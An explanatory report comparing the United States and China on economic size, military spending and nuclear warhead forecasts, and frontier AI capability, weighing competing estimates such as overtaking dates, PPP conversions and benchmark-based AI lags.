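Cebr's forecast date has moved by as much as twenty years between consecutive editions. It came forward in 2020 because China had weathered the first year of the pandemic better than the West (Burden, 2020, *U.S. economy to drop to No. 2 earlier due to pandemic*). By January 2022 the date was 2030 (Rapp and O'Keefe, 2022, *This chart shows how China will soar past the U.S*). In a later edition, described in Commersant's *The richest country in the world by 2038 revealed*, Cebr gave 2037 and warned that China's lead could be brief. UNIAN's *Росія вилетить з десятки* reports the latest change, from 2057 to 2045. Cebr's *World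 Economic League Table* attributes this change mainly to a lower forecast of American growth, with no material structural improvement in China.

In 2022 JCER dropped its predicted date for China's economy to overtake that of the United States, citing China's strict pandemic controls and shrinking workforce, and American restrictions on technology exports. In 2023 Bloomberg Economics expected China to pass the United States only in the mid-2040s, by a small margin, and then to fall behind again.

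Cebr's forecast that China would overtake the United States in 2028 assumed Chinese growth of 5.7 per cent a year for 2021–25. The official average was about 5.4 per cent, too close to the assumption to explain why the forecast failed. American growth was further from the forecast, at about 2.7 per cent a year for 2022–24 instead of the assumed 1.9. Most of the remaining error came from the difference in inflation between the two countries and the weaker yuan.

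The overtaking formula shows why the dates are so unstable. SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* gives the IMF's forecasts as 4.5 per cent growth for China in 2026 and 4 per cent in 2027, with 2.3 per cent for the United States in both years. Starting from the 2026 ratio of 66 per cent and holding American growth at 2.3 per cent gives these results:

| China's annual growth | Years to catch up | Overtaking date |
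|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 16 | 2042 |
| 4.5% | 20 | 2046 |
| 4.0% | 25 | 2051 |
| 3.5% | 36 | 2062 |
| 3.0% | 61 | 2087 |
| 2.5% | 213 | 2239 |
| 2.3% or less | – | Never |

The IMF's growth forecasts for 2026 and 2027 differ by half a percentage point, and using one instead of the other moves the date China overtakes the United States by five years. Rhodium's estimates of current growth would put that date in the late 2080s at the earliest. All these calculations assume constant growth, although China's population has been falling since 2022 and most economists expect its economic growth to slow further.

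These calculations also assume that relative prices and the exchange rate do not change. If the yuan rose 10 per cent in real terms, the wait at 4 per cent growth would fall from 25 years to 19. There is some reason to expect it to strengthen, since a poorer country's prices usually rise towards those of richer countries as it develops. Goldman Sachs relied on this in 2003, when it attributed about a third of the expected rise in the dollar output of Brazil, Russia, India and China to stronger currencies. In 2024 China's output at market rates was half its output at PPP, so its prices were about half the American level. But the yuan has weakened in most years since 2021. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that real exchange rates stay constant, and on that basis China's share in 2031 is still below its 2021 level.

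### Which measure matters for power

In September 2026 Paul Krugman told a European Central Bank conference that PPP is the better basis for comparing the economic power of states, mostly because exchange rates are too unstable. *Europe, the US, and China* (Frankel, 2026) replied that PPP estimates are unstable too. The World Bank's price surveys come years apart, and each one has changed the estimate of China's output. The 2005 survey cut it by 40 per cent, the 2011 survey raised it by 21 per cent, the 2017 survey cut it by 16 per cent and the 2021 survey raised it by 5 per cent.

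Frankel, a former member of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, also argues that power abroad depends on what a currency buys abroad. If China and the United States compete to put a naval base on a Pacific island, the value of their bids depends on the market exchange rate. The same is true of foreign loans and imported oil. *Unpacking China’s GDP*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, agrees with him, but notes that China has the world's largest share of output at PPP, about 19 per cent in 2024. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, also favours market rates for judging whether China's global influence has peaked. It expects the yuan to remain under pressure because Chinese savers want to move money abroad. However, governments pay for most of their soldiers, roads and factories at home, and PPP is the better guide to that spending.

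**Net resources.** Michael Beckley, an American political scientist, objects to using total output at either rate. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), he argues that a large, poor country uses up most of what it produces in feeding, policing and governing its own people, so it has little left with which to influence others. He tries to measure what remains by multiplying total output by output per person. If Y is output and N is population:

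Net power = Y × (Y/N) = Y²/N

China has about 4.1 times as many people as the United States, which makes a great difference to the comparison.

| China as a share of the United States | Total output | Beckley's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates, 2026 | 66% | 11% |
| PPP, 2024 | 131% | 41% |

Beckley tested his measure on wars and disputes since 1816 and found that it predicted the winners better than total output or the Correlates of War index. It explains why nineteenth-century China, with one of the world's largest economies, lost to Britain and Japan. It also fits German officials' low opinion of Russia from its defeat in 1905 until about 1912, when Russian rearmament began to alarm them.

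The formula is still a rough substitute for net resources, which nobody has measured directly. It gives output per person and total output equal weight, though no theory requires this. It also leaves out how much a government can take from its people. On Maddison's figures, Germany scored about twice as high as the Soviet Union in 1940, yet the Soviet Union survived the German invasion and, with American and British help, did most of the fighting that defeated the German army. A Communist government that can direct investment and conscript labour may get more from a given income than Beckley's measure suggests.

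Dollar figures may understate China's output most in industry, where falling prices hide rising production. If a car factory makes 20 per cent more cars and sells each for 20 per cent less, the value of its output falls by 4 per cent. Emont notes that China has been producing more goods than ever while their dollar value has stagnated. The Globalist's *How China Loses Economic Steam and Global Appeal* (2025) puts China's share of the world's gross manufacturing output at about 35 per cent, more than twice its share of the whole economy. Gross output counts components again each time a factory sells them on. When economists count only the value each factory adds, China's share is a little under 30 per cent, still far above the American share of about 17 per cent. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

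Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who both worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argued in *Underestimating China* (2025) that such advantages of scale matter more in a long contest than the recent slowdown. Research output also suggests growing Chinese strength. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in 2024 that China led in 57 of the 64 technologies it tracks, whereas the United States had led in 60 of them in 2003–07. But the institute counts highly cited papers, and a country can publish the best papers on jet engines without being able to build the best engines.

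The Soviet Union also led the world in many kinds of heavy industry, but its goods were often poor. China's goods compete with everyone else's, so there is less reason to think its output is overvalued. But some of that output exists because local governments subsidise factories that lose money, and the subsidies may become harder to afford. In *China's catch-up is faltering*, Capital Economics expects China's falling share of the world economy, measured in dollars, to limit the economic power it can project abroad.

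### A rising China and American policy

American officials and scholars have used estimates of China's growth to support two warnings. The older one is that China is rising and the United States must balance its power. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center put China's output at 10 per cent of America's in 2000 and 78 per cent in 2021, and said the change had "no precedent in world history". In March 2021 President Biden said China wanted to become the world's wealthiest and most powerful country and that this would not happen "on my watch". His 2022 National Security Strategy called China the only competitor with both the intent to reshape the international order and, increasingly, the power to do it.

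The evidence for a large rise is strong on every measure, including those that make China look weakest. It is much less clear that the expected overtaking date had a separate effect on policy. Between 2020 and 2024 the best-known forecasts moved the date back by many years or disappeared, while Washington kept its tariffs and tightened its controls on exports to China. American pressure on Japan did fade along with similar forecasts in the 1990s, but Japan was an ally. Washington is also concerned about Taiwan, which China could threaten even if its economy never overtakes that of the United States.

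### The argument about peaking powers

Hal Brands and Beckley gave the opposite warning in *Danger Zone* (2022). They argue that China is near the height of its power and more dangerous for that reason. A state whose rise is stalling while its rivals combine against it has less reason to wait than one that expects to grow stronger, and it may try to take what it can before its chance disappears. They cite China's ageing population, its debts and the fall in its official growth rate from 14 per cent in 2007 to 6 per cent in 2019. They expected the risk of war over Taiwan to be highest in the 2020s. Biden made a similar argument in August 2023, when he called China's economy "a ticking time bomb" and said that bad people with problems do bad things.

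Their main historical examples are Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), Beckley studied other great powers whose rapid growth had slowed over the past 150 years. He found that they usually became more repressive at home and more expansionist abroad, though they often expanded through colonies, trade barriers or investment rather than war with another great power.

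Each of the two main examples has another plausible explanation. The German economy was still growing in 1914, and Moltke worried about Russian railways and manpower, not a German slowdown. Japan attacked in 1941 after the United States and its partners had cut off most of its oil, a much more urgent reason than slow growth. Other powers reacted to decline by pulling back. Gorbachev gave up Eastern Europe, and Japan did not try to expand after 1990. In *Twilight of the Titans* (2018), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied great powers in relative decline since 1870 and found that most of them cut their commitments. Brands and Beckley can answer that Japan was a democracy under American protection, and that China, which is neither, has more in common with imperial Germany. With so few cases, each such exception makes the rule harder to test.

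The timing of China's actions does not settle whether the theory is right. China built military bases on reefs in the South China Sea from 2013 and imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020. Its share of world output, measured in dollars, was still rising at the time, so critics of the theory can say that it acted before its peak. But its growth had been slowing since 2007, which lets supporters say that the peak had already passed.

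### What Chinese leaders believe

The peaking argument holds only if China's leaders believe their country's position will worsen, but in public they mostly say the opposite. Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, said in January 2021 that time and momentum were on China's side. Party officials often use the phrase "the East is rising and the West is declining". In *The Long Game* (2021), Doshi used party documents to argue that Beijing became more assertive each time its leaders concluded that American power had slipped, first after the financial crisis of 2008 and again after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016. If he is right, China misjudging American decline could be as dangerous as the United States misjudging China's rise.

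Doshi's evidence includes texts that party leaders wrote for their own officials, which are better evidence than speeches to foreigners. But party texts also exist to keep up morale, and a leader who thought China had peaked would be unlikely to tell his officials. Xi has sounded less confident at other times, as in March 2023, when he said that Western countries led by the United States were trying to contain, encircle and suppress China.

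Xi has been more specific about his economic aims. In November 2020 he said it was entirely possible to double the size of the economy by 2035, which required average growth of 4.7 per cent a year. Based on the official results for 2021–25, China would still need to grow about 4.4 per cent a year for another decade, more than the IMF expects for 2027. If Rhodium's estimates are right, China is already far behind the pace it needs.

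Xi may not be hearing such estimates. In December 2024 Gao Shanwen, a prominent Chinese economist, said in Washington that he thought true growth had averaged perhaps 2 per cent over the previous two or three years. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi ordered an investigation and that the authorities barred Gao from speaking in public. Other economists in China now have good reason to keep low estimates to themselves.

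## China's military spending

China announced a defence budget of 1.91 trillion yuan for 2026, or about $277 billion, according to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* The budget rose 7 per cent from 2025 in yuan but about 13 per cent in dollars, because the yuan had strengthened.

The budget leaves out the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the military leadership. It also omits some military research, parts of the space programme, mobilisation funds, recruitment bonuses for students and the running costs of provincial bases. But it covers some things that most countries pay for from other budgets. The armed forces fund disaster relief and then claim the money back from civilian agencies, and they provide retired senior officers with offices, assistants and special access to hospitals.

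Outside estimates are therefore higher. For 2025, when the official budget was about $246.5 billion, SIPRI estimated $335.5 billion and the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British research body, $341 billion. The Pentagon's latest *Annual Report to Congress* on China (2025) estimates spending in 2024 at $304–377 billion, 32 to 63 per cent above the announced figure. In 2002 the Pentagon thought the real total might be four times the official one. Analysts now disagree more about how to convert China's spending into dollars than about the amount in yuan.

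### Converting the budget line by line

Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024), in *Estimating China’s Defense Spending*, added the missing items to the official budget for 2024 and converted each line to dollars separately. The last column shows the conversion rate their figures imply. The market rate was about 7.2 yuan per dollar. At a lower rate, the same spending is worth more dollars.

| Item, 2024 | Billion yuan | $ billion, market rate | $ billion, adjusted | Implied yuan per dollar |
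|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 1,670 | 232 | 321 | 5.2 |
| People's Armed Police | 183.7 | 25.5 | 30.9 | 5.9 |
| Coast guard | 19.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Military construction | 5.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Pensions and family support | 267.2 | 37.1 | 79.2 | 3.4 |
| Additional research | 250.5 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 7.2 |
| Total | 2,396 | 333 | 471 | 5.1 |

The official budget itself mixes three kinds of spending. For **personnel**, the authors compared actual pay. A recently promoted American sergeant earns about $2,730 a month and a Chinese one about 7,300 yuan, a rate of 2.7 yuan per dollar. They averaged this with the World Bank's PPP rate for household consumption, because armies also feed and clothe their soldiers.

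Spending on operations and training covers fuel, which has a world price, and ammunition, repairs and shelter, which are cheaper in China. The estimate gives equal weight to the market exchange rate, the PPP rate for the whole economy and the PPP rate for consumption.

**Equipment** spending is the hardest to convert into dollars. In the World Bank's price surveys, China's rate for machinery and equipment was 9.3 yuan per dollar, so comparable machines cost more in China than the market exchange rate suggests. Fravel and colleagues attribute this to imported technology, trade barriers and the cost of learning to make advanced products at home. Equipment took 42.4 per cent of China's reported military spending in 2024. That share of the official budget is about 708 billion yuan, worth $76 billion at the equipment rate, $98 billion at the market rate and $169 billion at the economy-wide PPP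 rate of 4.2.

However, the World Bank's category covers goods such as computers, vehicles and machine tools, and no survey covers the prices of weapons such as destroyers. The US Department of Defense reports that many developing countries buy Chinese weapons because they cost less than Western ones, though some buyers consider them less reliable. China may therefore make some weapons more cheaply than a rate of 9.3 implies. Even so, using the market rate for equipment would raise the total only to about $493 billion. *China's Defense Spending* (2024), by the same three authors, uses newer World Bank prices and puts the total at $474 billion.

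For a fair comparison, they also added American spending outside the Pentagon's budget, including $369 billion for veterans and $104 billion for homeland security. This brought the American total to about $1.3 trillion, and China's total was 36 per cent of that.

The veterans' budget greatly affects that percentage. Much of it pays for former service members' health care, which adds little to current military strength. If we remove veterans and pensions from both sides and count only the Coast Guard from homeland security, China's share rises to about 46 per cent.

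### Robertson's military PPP

The Australian economist Peter Robertson did much to popularise military PPP, a conversion rate based on the costs of defence itself. In its simplest form, if a budget B divides into shares s1, s2 and s3, with conversion rates r1, r2 and r3, its dollar value is:

B × (s1/r1 + s2/r2 + s3/r3)

The exchange rate used for labour can largely determine the estimate. In a 2019 study, Robertson put it at 1.2 yuan per dollar, based on the share of wages in national output and differences in skill. If personnel takes 30 per cent of the official 2024 budget, or about 500 billion yuan, that money is worth $70 billion at the market rate, $186 billion at the rate for sergeants' pay and $418 billion at Robertson's rate.

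Fravel and colleagues prefer the pay records because they are actual prices. They also doubt that a Chinese conscript serving two years is equivalent to an American professional, so even a correct wage comparison could overstate what China gets for its money.

Their own method has a similar bias, because it values Chinese forces only at American prices. Averaging comparisons at both countries' prices would normally give a lower figure, given the index-number problem.

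Robertson revised his assumptions in 2022 and 2023 and reached lower estimates. *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* (Beaver, 2024) reports his more recent figure for China's spending as about 59 per cent of the American defence budget. The $471 billion estimate is close to that, at 57 per cent of the Pentagon's $825 billion budget. Most of the apparent disagreement between 59 and 36 per cent therefore comes from what each side counts as American defence spending.

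### The case for $700 billion

In 2021 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that the Russian and Chinese defence budgets together exceeded America's "if all the cards are put on the table". In 2023 Dan Sullivan, a Republican senator from Alaska, cited an internal government document when he said that China's defence spending was "probably close to about $700 billion". Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published a similar estimate the following year.

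Fravel and colleagues argue that such figures are too high because analysts add items to China's budget without adding the American equivalents, and apply favourable exchange rates to spending where China has no price advantage. A 2020 study from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, put China's budget at 87 per cent of America's after subtracting research spending from the American total but not from the Chinese one.

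Even at the economy-wide PPP rate of 4.2 yuan to the dollar, the 2,396 billion yuan in their table comes to only $570 billion. For the total to reach the claimed $700 billion, China would have to be hiding about another 540 billion yuan, or the average conversion rate for all spending, including jet engines, would have to be about 3.4.

Wilson Beaver of the Heritage Foundation had defended higher figures a few months before their article appeared. He argued that government employees cost between 2.7 and four times as much in the United States as in China, and that the same must be true of soldiers. Using an estimate that Chinese personnel earn about a quarter of American pay, he valued China's $87 billion personnel budget for 2021 at $356 billion. With a ratio of 2.7, which is roughly the ratio between the two sergeants' pay, the budget would be worth about $235 billion.

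Beaver also believes that state companies do military research under civilian labels, and that stolen designs save China much of the cost of developing weapons. Hidden research would raise the total, but nobody has shown by how much. Stolen designs would let China get more for its money but would not raise its spending. He suggests that officials with secret information may have found more hidden spending than outsiders can. That is possible, but outsiders cannot check it because the US government has not published its method. The Pentagon's public estimate for 2024 is far below $700 billion, though it does not appear to be adjusted for Chinese prices. Multiplying the Pentagon's range by 1.4, the overall adjustment that Fravel and colleagues found, gives about $430–530 billion.

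### Budgets and accumulated forces

A budget covers one year, but a navy consists of ships that a country has bought over several decades. Suppose that a force loses 5 per cent of its value each year as equipment wears out. If equipment spending I has grown at a steady rate g for a long time, the value of the accumulated force is:

K = I × (1 + g)/(g + 0.05)

If China spent half as much as the United States on equipment, and its spending had grown by 7 per cent a year and America's by 1 per cent, China's accumulated force would be worth only about 26 per cent of America's. That force would keep growing for years even if the budget stopped rising, because China would still buy more equipment than wore out. China's total military spending did grow by about 7 per cent a year in constant prices, from $86 billion in 2006 to $335 billion in 2025.

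Military spending also doesn't always produce usable forces. The Pentagon blames corruption for faults such as malfunctioning lids on missile silos. A spending estimate can change even when the forces do not, as happened when the CIA revised its estimate of Soviet spending in 1976.

Fravel and colleagues therefore checked their result against counts of both countries' military equipment in 2022. The United States had more than twice as many modern combat aircraft as China, more than twice the naval tonnage and about two and a half times as many vertical launch cells, the tubes from which warships fire missiles. It had 11 large aircraft carriers, while China had two and a third was not yet in service. Each country had 53 attack submarines, but 47 of China's were diesel, while all of America's were nuclear-powered.

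The paper treats these gaps as too large for a country spending $700 billion a year. But a country that had only recently begun to spend that much would also have a small fleet, so the gaps are weaker evidence than they appear. The number of ships and aircraft China adds each year would be a better test.

Some direct counts favour China. According to UNIAN, American military intelligence told Congress that China had 3,450 missiles in 2025, including 550 intermediate-range DF-26s and about 400 ICBMs. Until 2019, a treaty with Moscow barred the United States from having ground-launched missiles of the DF-26's range. The Pentagon also expects China to have nine aircraft carriers by 2035, according to Air Force Times' *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (2025). That is a forecast, though, and American forecasts of Chinese nuclear forces have a poor record.

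### Forecasts of Chinese warheads

American agencies have both overestimated and underestimated the growth of China's nuclear stockpile.

| Forecast | Warheads expected | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1984 | More than 800 by 1994 | Low 200s even in 2020 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1999 | More than 460 by 2020 | Low 200s |
| Pentagon, 2020 | At least double the low 200s within a decade | More than 400 by 2022 |
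| Pentagon, 2021 | 700 by 2027, possibly 1,000 by 2030 | About 620 at the start of 2026 |
| Pentagon, 2022 | About 1,500 by 2035 | Not repeated in later reports |

The later figures are also estimates, since China has never published the size of its arsenal. It keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, away from the missiles, so analysts count launchers and decide how many warheads to assign to each. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) assigned 468 warheads to launchers in service and assumed that China had made another 132 for missiles it was still deploying, for a total of 600. They assigned warheads to only 100 of the 250 DF-26 launchers. If they had counted one for every DF-26 launcher, their total would have passed 600 without the additional 132. Outside estimates have been too high before. The Federation of American Scientists, the research group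 where Kristensen and Korda work, once reported that the stockpile appeared to be only half as large as analysts had thought.

The forecast of 1,500 warheads by 2035 seems to be a simple extrapolation. Kristensen and colleagues found that continuing the growth of 2019–21 gives the same number. They considered such growth feasible, but it would depend on how many of about 320 new silos China fills, how many warheads each missile carries and whether China makes more plutonium. Its existing stocks of uranium and plutonium might be enough for about 1,000 warheads.

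The Pentagon has not explained why it stopped repeating the forecast. In its 2025 report, it said production had slowed in 2024 but still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. SIPRI estimates that China added only about 20 in 2025, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. China would have to add about 76 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030.

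A faster pace is possible because the silos already exist. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of them. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, could not confirm this from commercial satellite images, though the Pentagon may have other sources. How far China goes also depends on its aims. Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that leaders have always sized the force against their main adversary, now the United States. On that reading, they may not be trying to match the American stockpile of about 3,700 warheads.

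### The figures in budget debates

Americans who want a smaller defence budget often point out that their country spends more than the next ten countries combined, while those who want a larger one cite the high estimates for China. In June 2023 members of Congress introduced the China Defense Spending Transparency Act, which would require the government to compare the two countries' spending. Under the bill, officials would count civilian technology with military uses for China but not for the United States, and would leave out veterans' benefits other than pensions. Those rules would have made China's spending look larger relative to that of the United States.

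Spending decisions are hard to trace to these estimates. The Trump administration requested a record $1.54 trillion for defence in the 2027 fiscal year, up from about $1.09 trillion the year before. The proposed increase nearly equals Fravel and colleagues' estimate of China's total military spending in 2024, so the administration was clearly not trying to match China's total.

Taiwan has promised to spend 5 per cent of its output on defence by 2030, and Japan's defence ministry is seeking a record 8.9 trillion yen, about $56 billion, for 2027. Both governments are responding to Chinese forces near their territory and to American pressure, as well as to China's budget. China's air and naval activity around Taiwan reached a record level in 2025, which Taiwan could observe without estimating China's spending in dollars.

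The warhead forecast has had a clearer influence on debate. *Understanding the Two Nuclear Peer Debate* (Mount, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) says the forecast of 1,500 warheads "transformed discourse" on American nuclear policy, inside and outside government. A general nominated to lead the Air Force still cited the figure in October 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025), although the Pentagon had left it out of its reports for 2023 and 2024. But the United States had planned its new ICBM, submarine and bomber before anyone found the Chinese silos in 2021. The Air Force has since agreed to expand production capacity for the B-21 bomber by 25 per cent, according to *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026). The B-21 also carries conventional weapons, so the warhead forecast may not be the reason.

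Beaver wants the government to rebuild the offices that estimated the cost of Soviet forces and to publish what they find. Planners could learn what a tank division cost to maintain from the CIA's item-by-item costing of Soviet forces, but not from a single budget total. Official Soviet figures were a poor substitute for the CIA's estimates. SIPRI relied on the official figures and reported Soviet spending of about $63 billion a year for 1970–73, while the CIA estimated $129–136 billion. SIPRI later raised its figures substantially.

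Beaver's examples also show how officials used the estimates. Donald Rumsfeld, as President Ford's defense secretary, gave unclassified briefings on Soviet spending to argue against cuts by Congress. In 1983 Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defense secretary, said, "You've got to build your budget on the Russian budget." Many of the CIA's dollar figures were public then, and that did not prevent misleading comparisons. It would still help if the government also released its prices and conversion rates. Fravel and colleagues put their calculations online, so a critic can change the rate for equipment and see how the total changes. Nobody outside the government can do that with the $700 billion estimate.

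## The gap between American and Chinese AI

American beliefs about China's AI have changed faster than beliefs about its economy or military. In January 2025 many investors concluded from a single Chinese model that China had caught up. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones, even though American companies have perhaps 16 times as much computing power.

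### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by a hedge fund, published a language model called V3 in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Both are open-weight, meaning DeepSeek published the trained parameters so that anyone can run and test them. R1 came close to the best American models, and reports soon spread that it had cost only $6 million to train.

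That figure came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which reported that training took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy American export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, this comes to $5.576 million.

Outsiders could check the hours. By a standard approximation, training takes six operations for each parameter in use and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

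6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip would have performed about 340 trillion operations a second. That is about a third of the H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) started from different assumptions, predicted 2.5 million chip-hours and called the agreement "remarkably good".

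So DeepSeek probably reported honestly, but the number covered only the final run. It excluded earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's paper said, and also left out salaries and the price of the hardware. Buying the 2,048 chips in the cluster would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each. R1 also needed further training on top of V3.

The cost of DeepSeek's final training run should be compared with the cost of another final run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar or lower quality, took 30.84 million hours on faster chips. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $62 million, 11 times as much as DeepSeek's run. Many people instead compared the $6 million for DeepSeek's single run with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres.

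### The reaction in January 2025

Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest such loss in American history, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

Cheap training did not reduce demand for chips, though investors had feared it would. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, told Congress in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year.

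80,000 Hours considers the claim that China had caught up half right. Chinese companies were closer than many Americans had thought, and DeepSeek's success was not a fluke, since Zhipu and Moonshot later released comparable models. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have always been at least four months behind.

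Some people also concluded that export controls had failed. V3 was weak evidence for that, because Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until October 2023. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the bans on advanced chips were a problem for his company and that money never had been.

Andreessen's comparison was apt in a way he may not have intended, since Americans had also drawn too large a conclusion from Sputnik.

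### The lag in months

Most analysts measure the gap by finding the first American model that scored as well as a given Chinese model on a set of tests, then counting the time between the two releases. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This figure does not directly measure the gap between the two countries, because American companies also publish open models and some Chinese models are closed. But it does set an upper limit on China's lag on the index as long as the highest-scoring open models are Chinese, as they were that spring. China's lag would be shorter if a closed Chinese model scored higher than the open ones.

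The individual scores give a similar result. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. The uncertainty is large. The range for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148, below OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, to 159, about level with the best American model of April 2026. Some of that uncertainty applies to every model on the index, so the gap is somewhat better known than the range suggests.

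The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests Chinese models because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed it to. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found a lag of about eight months. It used a method from educational testing, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

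CAISI fitted these values to the results and converted them to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

DeepSeek's own tests had shown V4 Pro roughly level with American models only two months old. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. On a public mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 96 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 99. On a private software test that CAISI had written, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI has an interest in the result, because it is part of a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but it chose its tests before it saw any scores. SPAR (2026), a research programme, compared 194 self-reported scores with independent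 ones and found that the self-reported scores were about five points too high on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

The best evidence on cyber attacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The tests covered particular cyber skills and simulated attacks on networks, so they do not measure how far China trails in science or mathematics.

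Later cyber results were less favourable to China. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released that month, practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the price. But when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, they found it far behind the leading American models at exploiting known flaws in Google's Chrome browser, The Decoder reported. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

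| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–25 | Chinese and American models, general index | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models from any country, general index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models, cyber only | 4–7 months |
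| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open model and closed models, cyber only | 6–7 months |

In late November, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that China's lag could grow to nine months.

### Estimates of China's chips

China gets computing power from its own factories, legal imports, smuggling and data centres abroad. Analysts know more about the factories than about the other sources. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese producer, will make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations reached 4 per cent even assuming that Huawei would make two million chips that year. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a lower estimate, cited in testimony to Congress published by the Hudson Institute. It expects Huawei to produce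 the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, about 1 to 2 per cent of the American total of 6.89 million.

Legal chip imports depend on what the American and Chinese governments allow. Before sales for 2026 were known, one independent forecaster expected Nvidia's older-generation H200 chip to supply about 60 per cent of the computing power China acquired that year, and Huawei about 25 per cent.

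Smuggling is much harder to measure. Using indictments and press investigations, Epoch AI counted smuggled chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected cases, its middle estimate was 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

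The wide range of smuggling estimates changes China's estimated total by less than a factor of two. The 300,000 documented smuggled chips equalled about a quarter of what China had made or bought legally, which implies about 1.2 million from those sources. Adding the smuggled chips gives a total of between 1.5 and 2.8 million.

Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports that the Institute for Progress thinks rented capacity could reach a quarter of China's total computing power by the end of 2026. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) suggests that renting might already add more than 60 per cent to China's computing power, which would make rented chips at least 37 per cent of the total. Because of renting and smuggling, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*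 describes its own estimate as reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

### Why a 16-fold advantage gives a lead of months

The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American AI companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, including what the Chinese companies rent. It converts this into an expected lead of 13 months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The lead is short because each step up in ability requires a multiple of the previous computing power. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If r is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power:

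Expected lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(r)

An eightfold advantage would give a lead of about 10 months, and a 32-fold advantage would give about 16. The uncertainty about smuggling is a little under one doubling, which changes the expected lead by about three months.

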